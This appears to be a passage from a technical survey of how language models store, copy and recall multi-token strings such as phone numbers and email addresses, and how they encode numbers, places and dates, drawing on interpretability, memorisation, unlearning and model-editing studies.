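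A model that stored one link and guessed the other would answer half the questions correctly from the stored link and guess half of the rest correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. So an accuracy of 75% or less isn't evidence that a model has stored both links. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Researchers outside the companies can't inspect those models' hidden states, so it is uncertain whether the models keep both links at one token or spread them over several.

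## How phone numbers and email addresses are recognised, copied and recalled

A model trained on a lot of text about the Space Needle can store its city, height and architect. A phone number usually has no such facts attached to it, and its digits have no meaning that would help a model reconstruct them. A tokenizer might split the fictional number 555-0142 into "555", "-", "01" and "42", though tokenizers differ, and Llama-2's would give each digit its own token. A model may have to recognise this string as a phone number, copy it from earlier in the prompt, or recall it from training. The last token's role may differ between these tasks.

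### Features for a phone number

Two different features could reasonably have the label "phone number". One marks every token that belongs to a number, and the other marks the point where a number is complete. In "Call 555-0142." they might behave like this (the values are invented):

| Feature | Call | 555 | - | 01 | 42 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a phone number | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
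| Phone number complete | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

The first feature starts at 0.5 because "555" could also begin a price or a street address. "Call" makes a phone number likely, so the model can predict one early. The value should be lower after "Order no."

The second feature stays below 1 at "42" because the text might continue as "555-0142-88", which could be a part number. The causal mask gives "42" the same hidden state whether the text ends there or continues, and only the next token distinguishes the two cases. A model that has learned the usual length of American local numbers can still predict with near certainty that the number ends at "42". Email addresses are less regular in length. For example, "dana.lopez@example.co" is a complete address and also the beginning of "dana.lopez@example.co.uk".

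Checking candidate features against a regular expression, as Nanda suggests, doesn't show which kind a researcher has found, because the expression matches a whole string and the researcher still has to decide which tokens get the label. A probe will tend to find the first kind of feature if every token gets the label, and the second if only the last token does.

The online feature database Neuronpedia lists a candidate phone-number feature from GPT-2 small. It is one of 24,576 features in a sparse autoencoder for the hidden states that enter layer 8, and it is active on 0.043% of tokens. GPT-3.5 Turbo automatically labelled it "phone numbers in the format of area code and phone numbers with certain digits", so the label is a guess and not the result of a test.

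The output tokens that the feature promotes most include "00", "70" and "503", which could continue a phone number, but also "mph", "dB" and "ILCS" (an abbreviation used in citing Illinois law), which tend to follow other kinds of number. The feature may therefore be broader than its label. This is weak evidence, because such a list does not reflect what the remaining layers do with the feature.

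The label and the promoted tokens don't show where in a number the feature fires. To find out, researchers could run GPT-2 on many numbers in varied contexts and record the activation at each token. They would also need texts that are identical through the last digit and differ after it, to see what the next token adds.

### From token scores to span scores

*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector that Goodfire, an interpretability company, built with Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, to filter personal data out of the English and Japanese messages that users send to Rakuten's AI agent. A second, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message alongside the agent's main model. At every token, the detector converts the smaller model's hidden state at the end of layer 12 into sparse-autoencoder features. A classifier then labels the token as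 part of a personal name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

Users care about whole phone numbers, so Goodfire scored whole items. An exact match requires the predicted item to have the same first and last token as the labelled one. A partial match requires only that the detector assigns at least half of the item's tokens to some class of personal data, which may be the wrong class. The rules would give these results for 555-0142:

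| Tokens flagged | Share of the number flagged | Partial match | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "555", "-", "01", "42" | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| "-", "01", "42" | 75% | Yes | No |
| "42" | 25% | No | No |
| All four and the full stop | 100% | Yes | No |

A detector that responded only to completed numbers would fail by both measures. An exact match requires the right decision at "555", where the hidden state contains nothing about the other digits, so the detector has to rely on the preceding words and on "555" itself.

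Goodfire trained its detectors on synthetic messages, to avoid using customers' data, and tested them on both synthetic and real ones. Detectors that used sparse-autoencoder features generalised better to real messages than those that used raw hidden states. The sparse-autoencoder detectors found as many exact matches as a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a smaller language model, but fewer partial matches. DeBERTa reads text in both directions, so when it processes "555" it can use the "0142" that comes later. This may explain part of its advantage, but DeBERTa was also fine-tuned for the task, while Goodfire left Llama unchanged.

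The best detector scored 96% on F1, which combines precision and recall. When Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data, it scored 51%. Llama's hidden states evidently contain information about these strings that is often missing from its answers. The detector also had an advantage because it was trained on examples of exactly what counted as personal data.

Goodfire reports results for whole items, so it's unclear whether the signal is stronger at the last digit than at the first. Scoring the first, middle and last tokens separately would show this, and the detector already produces the predictions needed.

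### Copying token by token

A model can repeat a phone number that is already in the prompt without recognising it as a phone number. For example, if a message contains "Dana: 555-0142" and the model has written "Dana's number is 555-", attention heads called induction heads can supply the next token.

Induction heads depend on an attention head in a lower layer, which adds information about the preceding token to each hidden state. The state at the first "01" therefore includes the information that the previous token is "-". At the second "-", the induction head attends to the first "01" because of this information, and raises the score of "01" as the next token. After the model writes "01", the same process raises the score of "42".

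No step requires a vector for the whole number. But the process can fail if the message also contains someone else's number, 555-0199, because both "42" and "99" then follow "01". Matching a few more tokens doesn't help because both numbers start with "555-01", so the model has to use the link to Dana.

Some attention heads copy units larger than a single token. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) call these concept induction heads in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. They looked for them using words such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt contained a sequence of random tokens followed by the word, then the same random tokens and the word's first token, "w". In a corrupted version, they replaced the first half of the prompt, so the model had nothing to copy.

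They then took one head's output from the clean run, at the position just before the second "w", and inserted it into the corrupted run. With *c₂* for the word's second token and *a* for the head's output, its score is the average over many words of

$$P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt, clean } a) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt})$$

A head that copies only the next token would supply "w" at this position. If a head's output also makes "ax" more likely one step later, the head has probably copied more of the word. To find ordinary induction heads, the researchers used random tokens instead of words and measured the effect on the next token.

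In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, tested on 1,024 names from CounterFact, there was little overlap between the best token-copying heads and the best concept heads. The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token-copying heads attend to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". The last token of a familiar word therefore matters for copying as well as for recalling facts, because a head can read information about the whole word there.

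A head may carry a little of an arbitrary string beyond the next token, but much less than it carries of a familiar name. Feucht and colleagues measured how strongly a head could promote the second of several random tokens, and in all four models the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names.

The researchers also disabled heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages from unrelated text. The model's task was to copy a list of ten items or to give a translation, synonym or antonym for each. These are the results for Llama-2-7b:

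| Task | Token-copying heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Copy English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy falls |

Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly. In Pythia-6.9b, the effect of disabling token-copying heads was less clear.

With 32 token-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7b tended to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to copy, for example changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into a one-line expression with much the same meaning. A phone number can't be paraphrased, so a copy that is still recognisable as a local number but has a wrong digit is useless.

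In another experiment, Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b translated a word from Spanish to Italian. When they inserted these outputs while the model translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese, it often wrote the Chinese translation of the Spanish word instead. These heads therefore carry something closer to a word's meaning than to its spelling.

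Copying an email address may require both concept heads and token-copying heads. In "dana.lopez47@example.com", concept heads could help with "lopez" and "example", while "47" probably depends on token-copying heads. This extrapolates from Feucht and colleagues' results on words and random tokens, since they did not test contact details.

### Why the prompt can hold the string

A single hidden state can store a seven-digit phone number. Specifying one of the ten million possible numbers takes about 23 bits, and the hidden state is a vector with thousands of entries. But the model would need weights that write any possible number into that vector and other weights that read the digits out in the right order.

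While a phone number is still in the text, induction heads can copy it by reading each token from its own position. They work the same way for a number that never appeared in training, so training puts little pressure on the model to combine the tokens of 555-0142 into one vector. This is consistent with the result of Morand and colleagues, who could rarely recover a random three-token sequence from its last hidden state.

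To start copying a phone number after "Dana's number is", the model must first find the number that belongs to Dana, because nothing in the new text matches the token just before "555" in the earlier text. It might use a feature that marks the string as a phone number, or information about Dana that attention has carried to the digits. Once it has written "555", it can copy the rest token by token. A completion feature at "42" might help the model find the number but isn't needed to copy it.

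### Recall that starts again at each token

If the number isn't in the prompt, the digits have to come from the weights. With *q* for a question about Dana's number, the probability of the answer is

$$P(\text{555-0142} \mid q) = P(\text{555} \mid q)\,P(\text{-} \mid q, \text{555})\,P(\text{01} \mid q, \text{555-})\,P(\text{42} \mid q, \text{555-01})$$

The model might look up the full number at the end of Dana's name or at the end of the question, then produce it piece by piece. Or it might look up only "555" at first, then use the question and "555-" as the cue for "01", and the question and "555-01" as the cue for "42". In the second case, no hidden state would have to contain the full number.

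Some tokens may not require a lookup. The American numbering system reserves 555-0100 to 555-0199 for fiction, so if the context suggests an invented number, a model could write "555-01" from general knowledge and look up only "42", the part specific to Dana.

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) studied how models recall longer passages. They continued training Pythia models from saved checkpoints, once with the usual data and once with new passages inserted at regular intervals. The two resulting models were nearly identical, except that only one had memorised the passages. The passages were 256 tokens long and came from web pages newer than Pythia's original training data. The researchers also inserted versions with the tokens shuffled.

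They then had the second model continue a memorised passage while replacing hidden states in the preceding text, one at a time, with states from unrelated text. The further the model got into the passage, the fewer tokens any single replacement could change, whereas replacing a state that contained the entire continuation should have disrupted every token. Many later tokens depended on nearby text, as when a closing bracket follows from an opening one. Huang and colleagues conclude that no representation of the preceding text encodes the whole memorised sequence.

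Replacing one state at a time can miss information that the model holds in several places. If two positions both contained the passage, the model could recover from losing either. In their other experiment, which is less open to this objection, they took hidden states from the model that had memorised a passage and inserted them, one layer at a time, into the model that hadn't.

The receiving model could often produce the next memorised token and sometimes the one after it, but almost never the next four. This suggests that the inserted states did not contain the whole passage and that later tokens require another lookup, in weights the receiving model lacked. Alternatively, the states may have contained the whole passage, but the receiving model had never learned to extract it.

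A model trained without the passages still predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly, and the researchers left these tokens out of the second experiment. Digits in a phone number are rarely that predictable, so the shuffled passages are a better comparison for phone numbers. In text without clear structure, the memorised tokens depended on more of the preceding tokens, particularly rare ones. If the same is true of phone numbers, every digit of the answer could depend on an unusual surname in the question.

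The models also memorised shuffled passages less well than ordinary ones. After a single exposure, in a batch of 128 training sequences, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced at most about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage and five of a shuffled one. A single exposure has less effect in larger batches. Even five tokens is longer than the phone number 555-0142, which has four, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model must see a phone number to learn it.

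Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, likewise found that memorisation of paragraphs is spread, unevenly, over several layers and components. Memorised paragraphs produced larger gradients in the lower layers than other text did, and one low-layer attention head attended mainly to rare tokens.

Stoehr and colleagues also found that changing a few distinctive tokens early in the preceding text often corrupted the entire continuation. This could happen even if those tokens didn't hold the continuation. The model may use the same rare token at each step, with that token's hidden state containing only a cue. One early mistake can also corrupt everything after it by giving the model the wrong context for its next lookup.

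Neither study traces how a model recalls a phone number or email address, position by position. GPT-2 XL appears to have information about Seattle at the end of "Space Needle", but these results don't show whether any model stores a whole phone number at the end of its owner's name. An experiment could replace the hidden state at the end of the name before the model produces each digit in turn. If the state matters for the first digit, later replacements should have no effect if the model then relies on what it has already retrieved, but should still change the answer if it reads that state again for each digit.

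### Removing memorised contact details

A language model writes an email address token by token, so a developer who wants to stop the model from reproducing the address only needs to make it get one token wrong. *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) therefore targets only the two rarest tokens of each string.

For each target token, REVS selects layers whose MLP output ranks that token highly. Within those layers, it looks for neurons that are strongly active on the prompt and whose output vectors favour the token. It multiplies a neuron's output vector *n* by the model's output matrix *U*, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. It lowers the target's score and then converts the changed scores *v* back with the pseudoinverse of *U*, an approximate inverse for matrices that have no exact one:

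$$v = U n, \qquad v_t \leftarrow \text{a lower score}, \qquad n_{\text{new}} = U^{+} v$$

Ashuach and colleagues tested this on 205 email addresses and 203 web addresses that Llama-3-8B had memorised in its original training. They also fine-tuned the model on 200 invented sentences so that it memorised the social security numbers in them. Social security numbers are the closest of the three kinds of string to phone numbers.

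Their efficacy score is based on whichever of the two target tokens falls further in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and it reaches 100 if that token is no longer among the top 100. Specificity is the percentage of other memorised strings that the model still reproduces exactly. The overall score is the harmonic mean of efficacy and specificity, and for the social security numbers it also includes performance on unseen prompts.

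| Strings | Efficacy | Specificity | Overall, REVS | Overall, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | 98.9 | 82.2 | 89.6 | 37.0 |
| Email addresses | 59.7 | 65.7 | 62.4 | 50.3 |
| Web addresses | 78.2 | 30.9 | 44.3 | 28.0 |

An average efficacy of 59.7 means that for at least 40% of the email addresses, both target tokens were still among the 100 most likely. The model also lost about a third of the addresses it was supposed to keep. The result for social security numbers may be better partly because the model learned them through recent fine-tuning, and not only because they are digits. After their removal, the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 47.8% to 44.2%.

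REVS works on the tokens as the model is about to write them, so it doesn't need to find a place where the whole address is stored, and its success isn't evidence for or against such a place. Demoting "42" would keep the model from writing 555-0142 correctly whether it had looked up the whole number in advance or was looking up one token at a time.

Suppressing a string in one context may also leave it available in others. Huang and colleagues tested three other removal methods on 50-token passages that a small model, GPT-Neo 125M, had memorised. After gradient ascent, the model still reproduced an average of 19 tokens when given the original prompt. The longest match over a set of altered prompts averaged 31 or 35 tokens, depending on the kind of alteration. Pruning neurons worked better, leaving 4 tokens for the original prompt and 11 or 14 for altered ones, but it often made the model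 repeat itself. These results fit the view that several cues can trigger recall of a memorised passage.

### Writing long answers into the weights

ROME and MEMIT insert a fact by finding one vector, at the last token of the subject, that makes the model give the new answer. For "Paris", the vector has to change the prediction of one token. For an answer of *m* tokens, the same vector δ has to work at every step:

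$$\log P(Y \mid X, \delta) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P\left(y_t \mid X, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, \delta\right)$$

*X* is the question and *Y* is the answer, made up of tokens *y*. The later tokens depend on δ only through attention to the edited position, and they also depend on the text the model has already written. In *AnyEdit*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue that a single edited token has too little influence on a long answer, and that answers such as code or mathematical derivations have a very low probability before the edit, so the edit has to change more. In their tests, MEMIT and a later method, AlphaEdit, were much less successful when the answer was longer than 30 tokens.

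AnyEdit divides the answer into chunks. At the end of the question, it finds a vector that makes the model output the first chunk. At the last token of that chunk, it finds another vector that makes the model output the second, and so on. It then updates the weights so that they produce all these vectors. If the phone number 555-0142 were split into chunks of two tokens, the first vector would make the model output "555-", and the second, at the hyphen, would make it output "0142".

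Jiang and colleagues compared editing methods on UnKEBench, a set of questions with free-text answers. The scores use ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the intended wording the model reproduces in the right order. AnyEdit\* is a version of AnyEdit that retrains a whole layer.

| Method | Positions edited per answer | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| ROME | 1 | 23.7 | 31.5 |
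| MEMIT | 1 | 30.5 | 38.0 |
| UnKE | 1 | 93.3 | 91.0 |
| AnyEdit | 1 per chunk | 93.0 | 94.9 |
| AnyEdit\* | 1 per chunk | 99.7 | 98.8 |

ROME leaves Llama's score unchanged, while AnyEdit reproduces almost the entire answer. UnKE does nearly as well as AnyEdit, although it edits only one position. UnKE, from *Everything is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2024), finds one hidden state, at the last token of the question, that leads to the full answer, then trains an entire layer, including attention, to produce that state.

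One vector can therefore start a long and specific answer, at least up to the lengths in this benchmark. ROME and MEMIT must fail partly because of where they edit, or because of how little of the layer they can change. Jiang and colleagues, whose dataset includes answers of up to 458 tokens, found that UnKE also deteriorates on longer answers, so the number of positions does seem to matter when answers are long enough.

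Deng and colleagues also tested ROME and MEMIT with edits at the end of the question instead of the end of the subject. On a set of ordinary facts, ROME's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 44.1% on the original questions and from 68.4% to 23.6% on rephrased ones. MEMIT's fell from 74.8% to 37.6% on the original questions. ROME and MEMIT therefore work better at the last subject token, although UnKE succeeds at the end of the question with a more flexible update.

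For contact details, editing at the end of the question has an advantage over editing at the name. If the name comes first, an edit at the last token of "Dana Lopez" has to use one vector for both her phone number and her email address, as with the Space Needle's city and architect. The hidden state at the end of the question can already reflect which of the two the user wants.

In *AnyEdit*, the chunks have a fixed length or follow sentence boundaries. *AnyEdit++* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2026) instead starts a new chunk at the tokens that are least predictable to the model. Compared with fixed-length chunks, this raised the average BLEU score, another measure of matching wording, from 72.6 to 75.0 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 42.3 to 50.1 in Llama-2-7B. Almost every group of digits in a phone number is hard to predict, so this rule would tend to put an edit just before each group.

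Tian and colleagues justify it partly by measuring how strongly the prediction of a token depends on earlier hidden states. In an example from Llama-3.1-8B, the prediction depended most on the immediately preceding position, and the dependence fell sharply with distance. They present this as a general principle, but they assume that attention to any one distant position is weak. Induction heads are an exception because they can attend strongly to a digit far back in the text.

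Editing at several positions creates a further difficulty, which resembles the interference between similar keys in ROME. Tian and colleagues show that the disturbance to chunk *j* from the other edits is at most

$$\sum_{t \ne j} \|\delta_t\|\,\left|k_t^{T} A\, k_j\right|$$

Here *k* is the key at an edited position, δ is the change the edit makes there, and *A* is a matrix computed from the model's ordinary keys. Suppose a developer inserts 555-0142 for Dana and 555-0199 for Sam. The second edit for each number is at the hyphen after "555", so the two keys may be very similar. The update can keep the numbers distinct only if the hidden states at the two hyphens still contain enough information about whose number each one is.

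Fine-tuning avoids much of this. Tian and colleagues also tested a fine-tuning method called FT-UKE on the same long answers in Llama-3.1-8B. It reached an average BLEU score of 99.9 without their own method of choosing chunks. A model can evidently learn long strings almost perfectly if training has enough freedom to change its weights.

None of these editing experiments used phone numbers or email addresses. A phone number such as 555-0142 is four to eight tokens long, well below the length at which MEMIT began to fail, so a single edit might be enough to insert it. But its digits are arbitrary, and a model that wrote 555-0143 would score well on overlap with the intended answer even though the number was wrong.

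## How quantities and categories are encoded across tokens

Most numbers stand for an amount, unlike a phone number such as 555-0142. A model may have to compare a house price of $123,456 with another price, which requires using the pieces "123" and "456" together. Other quantities don't appear in the text as digits, such as the release date of "Bohemian Rhapsody", the latitude of the Space Needle, or the number of characters between a word and the start of its line.

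### Probing for a value

A binary feature is either present or absent, like "this text is in French", and a probe for it needs only one direction and a threshold. A categorical feature takes one of several separate values, such as the country a landmark is in. The usual probe has one direction *w* for each value and picks the value with the highest score:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c\,(w_c \cdot h + b_c)$$

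A continuous feature is a quantity, like a price or a latitude. The simplest probe is a linear regression, which works well if the hidden state moves steadily in one direction as the quantity grows. But a model may place the values along a curve through several dimensions, as a clock face places the hours around a circle in two. To find a circle on which a quantity *y* repeats with period *T*, researchers fit two directions together:

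$$w_1 \cdot h \approx \cos\frac{2\pi y}{T}, \qquad w_2 \cdot h \approx \sin\frac{2\pi y}{T}$$

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, gives a method for curves of unknown shape. It searches for functions *f* of the quantity that a linear probe can predict well, starting with the most predictable, and then finds the direction *u* that goes with each. The estimated curve is

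$$\phi(y) = u_1 f_1(y) + \cdots + u_d f_d(y)$$

The choice of probe limits what a researcher can find. A probe that places numbers in order along a straight line can't separate odd from even with a threshold, because 41 lies between 40 and 42. A probe that places them on a circle with period 2 puts odd and even numbers on opposite sides, but doesn't capture their size. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes did poorly on three-digit arithmetic in a Gemma model, while other types of probe accurately recovered the model's answer from the deeper layers.

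### The place-value problem

Model families split numbers into tokens differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), early Llama models and Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. The second kind of tokenizer splits 12345 into "123" and "45", and 123456 into "123" and "456". The token "123" stands for 12,300 in the first number and 123,000 in the second, but its hidden state is the same in both because of the causal mask, so no probe at that token could distinguish the two values.

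The model can still hold the value of the number so far. If the next token is a number *t* with *d* digits, the value changes from *v* to

$$v' = 10^d\,v + t$$

When "123" is followed by "45", the value becomes 100 × 123 + 45 = 12,345, and when it is followed by "456", the value becomes 1,000 × 123 + 456 = 123,456. The result at each token is correct if the number ends there. The number must end after "45", because another digit would have made that token three digits long, but more digits could follow "456".

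A model could also skip this calculation and store the pieces separately, recording that the current token is 456 and the previous one is 123. This would let it repeat the number and perhaps compare it with another of the same length.

The splits also affect arithmetic. Splitting from the left turns 12345 into "123", "45" and 123456 into "123", "456". A model adding these numbers must not line up the two "123" tokens, since one stands for ten times as much as the other. Splitting from the right gives "12", "345" and "123", "456", so the first tokens both count thousands and the second tokens both count ones. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* cites earlier experiments in which splitting from the left reduced accuracy, and splitting from the right or into single digits improved it. Splitting from the right still leaves the first token's value uncertain until the model reads further, because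 "12" could begin 12,345 or 12,345,678.

The same difference applies to answers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that after "347 + 231 =", Llama 3 has to produce "578" in one step, whereas Gemma 2 only has to produce "5" and can leave the other digits for later. But Gemma 2 still has to account for any carry from the lower digits before it produces the first one. In 347 + 253, the hundreds digits add up to 5, but the answer starts with 6 because of a carry.

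### Digits on circles

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first examined the errors Llama 3 8B makes. When the model added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit of the answer. The model also compared pairs of numbers that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was wrong on 6% of pairs that differ in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. If the model compared positions on a noisy number line, pairs that differ in the hundreds should have been by far the easiest.

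They then trained a circular probe for each digit, using the hidden state at the last token of the number. For digit *x* in base *b*, the probe maps the hidden state to the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi x}{b},\; \sin\frac{2\pi x}{b}\right)$$

The probes were trained on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the other 200. The base-10 probes got every digit right for 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layer 3 and above. Probes in most other bases reached at most about 20%, although base 5 did somewhat better. A probe that used a single circle for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time.

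Levy and Geva tested whether the model uses these circles by editing the hidden state at layer 3 of Llama while it completed "375 + 0 =" and similar prompts. Opposite points on a ten-digit circle are five digits apart, so reversing the hidden state's component in the plane of the tens circle should turn 375 into 325. The output was exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and close to it in about half. A comparable edit along a single linear direction succeeded in less than 1% of cases. The model therefore uses the circles to some extent, but the low rate of exact success means it may also use other representations. Some information may also have left the token before layer 3.

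Levy and Geva cite an earlier study in which linear probes gave predictions that correlated strongly with the number but were rarely exact. The two results are compatible. Suppose a probe for numbers from 0 to 999 has a typical error of 10. The variance of the numbers is about 83,333, so

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{10^2}{83{,}333} \approx 0.999$$

The probe's R² is close to 1, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means always guessing the average. But if its errors follow a normal distribution, its prediction rounds to the right number only about 4% of the time. A linear direction can therefore encode a number's approximate size while other directions encode its exact digits.

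### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine a line with circles. They model the hidden state at a number *a* as a matrix *C* times a list of nine functions, which consists of *a* itself and the sine and cosine for four periods:

$$h_a = C\left[a,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \ldots,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{T}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

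A line and one circle together form a helix, which moves forward as it turns. Kantamneni and Tegmark also call a line combined with several circles a helix.

Researchers used activation patching to test how well a helix fits GPT-J's hidden states for numbers. They ran the model on an addition problem with the first number changed, then replaced that number's hidden state with the helix's approximation of the state for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real hidden state, 6.13 for a version that kept only its main principal components, and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. So the helix keeps most of what GPT-J uses for addition. It did worse than the principal components on multiplying by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65), integer division and solving a simple equation, which suggests that the hidden states contain structure that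 the helix misses.

Representing numbers as points on circles makes addition easy because their angles can be added. In 37 + 45, 37 is 7/10 of a turn around the circle with period 10, and 45 is 5/10 of a turn. The sum is 12/10 of a turn, which ends at the same point as 2/10 and gives the units digit of 82. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both numbers to the last prompt token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an output. As in factual recall, the model represents each item at the item's own token and produces the answer at the end of the prompt.

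The helix and Levy and Geva's digit circles overlap more than their descriptions suggest. For a two-digit number with tens digit *t* and units digit *u*, the circle with period 10 depends only on *u*, so it is the same as the units circle. The angle on the circle with period 100 is

$$\frac{2\pi a}{100} = \frac{2\pi t}{10} + \frac{2\pi u}{100}$$

The first term is the angle on the tens circle, and the second adds less than one step between neighbouring tens digits. Without noise, a probe that corrects for the average size of the second term can always round to the right tens digit. A successful tens-digit probe therefore doesn't show whether the model represents the tens digit separately or uses a smooth circle with period 100.

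Some of the evidence for such circles comes from Fourier analysis, which measures how strongly a pattern repeats at each period. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, show that a strong period of 10 doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can find the last digit. They construct an artificial one-dimensional representation,

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\left\lfloor \frac{n}{10} \right\rfloor$$

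With *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.01, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 are at 7, 7.01 and 7.02, so all numbers ending in 7 are close together. With *B* = 20, they are at 7, 27 and 47, with numbers ending in other digits between them, and hardly any linear classifier can separate them from the rest. The period-10 pattern is equally strong in both cases.

Fu and colleagues found the same mismatch in trained models. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger period-10 component than a transformer trained on the same text, but linear probes recovered the last digits of numbers from the LSTM only at chance level. The transformer scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose their periods partly from a Fourier spectrum, but they rely on the patching experiments to argue for the helix.

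### Numbers of several tokens

Only some of the tests required a model to combine tokens. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) used by far the longest numbers.

| Test | Numbers | Tokens per number |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark, helix for addition | 0 to 99 | 1 |
| Levy and Geva, changed digits in Llama 3 8B | 0 to 999 | 1 |
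| Levy and Geva, probes in Llama 3 8B | 1 to 2,000 | 1 or 2 |
| Levy and Geva, probes in Mistral 7B | 1 to 2,000 | 1 to 4 |
| Štefánik and colleagues, probes for earlier pieces | 10³ to 10¹⁸ | 2 to 6 |

The helix result therefore can't show where a model represents a number split into tokens such as "123" and "456". Even for single-token numbers, the result may not extend far, because the main linear component in GPT-J jumps at 100, as if the model treated three-digit numbers separately. Levy and Geva's result for Mistral is more informative because Mistral uses one token per digit, so almost every number they tested had several tokens. The hidden state at the last token usually contained all the digits.

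Štefánik and colleagues put longer numbers into sentences from BBC news and used a probe built from sine waves to read each number's tokens from the hidden state of its last token. In a Llama 3 model with about a billion parameters, the probe identified the token just before the last with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. The tuned lens, a general-purpose method, recovered at most about half of the tokens even at short range. The researchers conclude that the tuned lens underestimates what the hidden states contain.

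This contrasts with the ends of names, where token information fades, but the 99% may partly reflect what hidden states normally retain about the previous token. The experiment also recovers each piece separately, so it doesn't test whether the last token holds the combined value, 123,456, in a form the model could compare with another price.

Results on remainders can mislead in a similar way. Fu and colleagues report near-perfect probes for the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10, even for numbers that span several tokens. These remainders depend only on the final digit, which is in the last token, so the probes don't need information from earlier tokens. The remainder after division by 3 would be a better test because it depends on every digit.

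However, training on numbers that span several tokens may encourage circular representations. Fu and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on addition. The models learned circular representations when the numbers took several tokens, which made each output token a sum that wrapped around to zero at 1,000. When each number was a single token, what the models learned depended on the optimiser and the random seed.

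### Places and dates at the end of a name

The models in these experiments could read the number from the prompt. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for quantities that the model has to supply from its weights. They collected the names of places with known coordinates, along with historical figures, creative works and news headlines with known dates. They ran each name through Llama-2 and Pythia models and fitted linear regressions to the hidden state at its last token. These are the R² scores on held-out names, at 60% of the model's depth:

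| Names | Quantity | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | Latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the US | Latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | Latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

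Probes with an extra nonlinear layer did little better. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Putting a request for the coordinates or date before the name made almost no difference, so the model seems to compute them with or without a request, as Pythia does with an athlete's sport. Capitalising the whole name lowered accuracy, probably because it disrupts detokenization.

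For headlines, reading from a full stop after the headline gave better results than reading from its last token. For the other datasets, Gurnee and Tegmark recorded only the last token of the name, so their results don't show how much earlier tokens contain. Some names also contain part of the answer. About a quarter of the worldwide places came with a state or province. The researchers rewrote names like "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token wouldn't name the state, but attention can still bring "Iowa" to that token.

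A good score also doesn't prove that the model has anything like a map. It might have a separate yes-or-no feature for each country, and the probe could supply the geography itself:

$$\text{latitude} \approx \sum_c (\text{central latitude of country } c) \times (\text{feature for country } c)$$

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then tested them on places in that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random predictions would give an error of 0.5. In Llama-2-70b, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others, but not at the right coordinates. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. The researchers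 call the evidence for geography weak, since features for larger regions could produce the same result.

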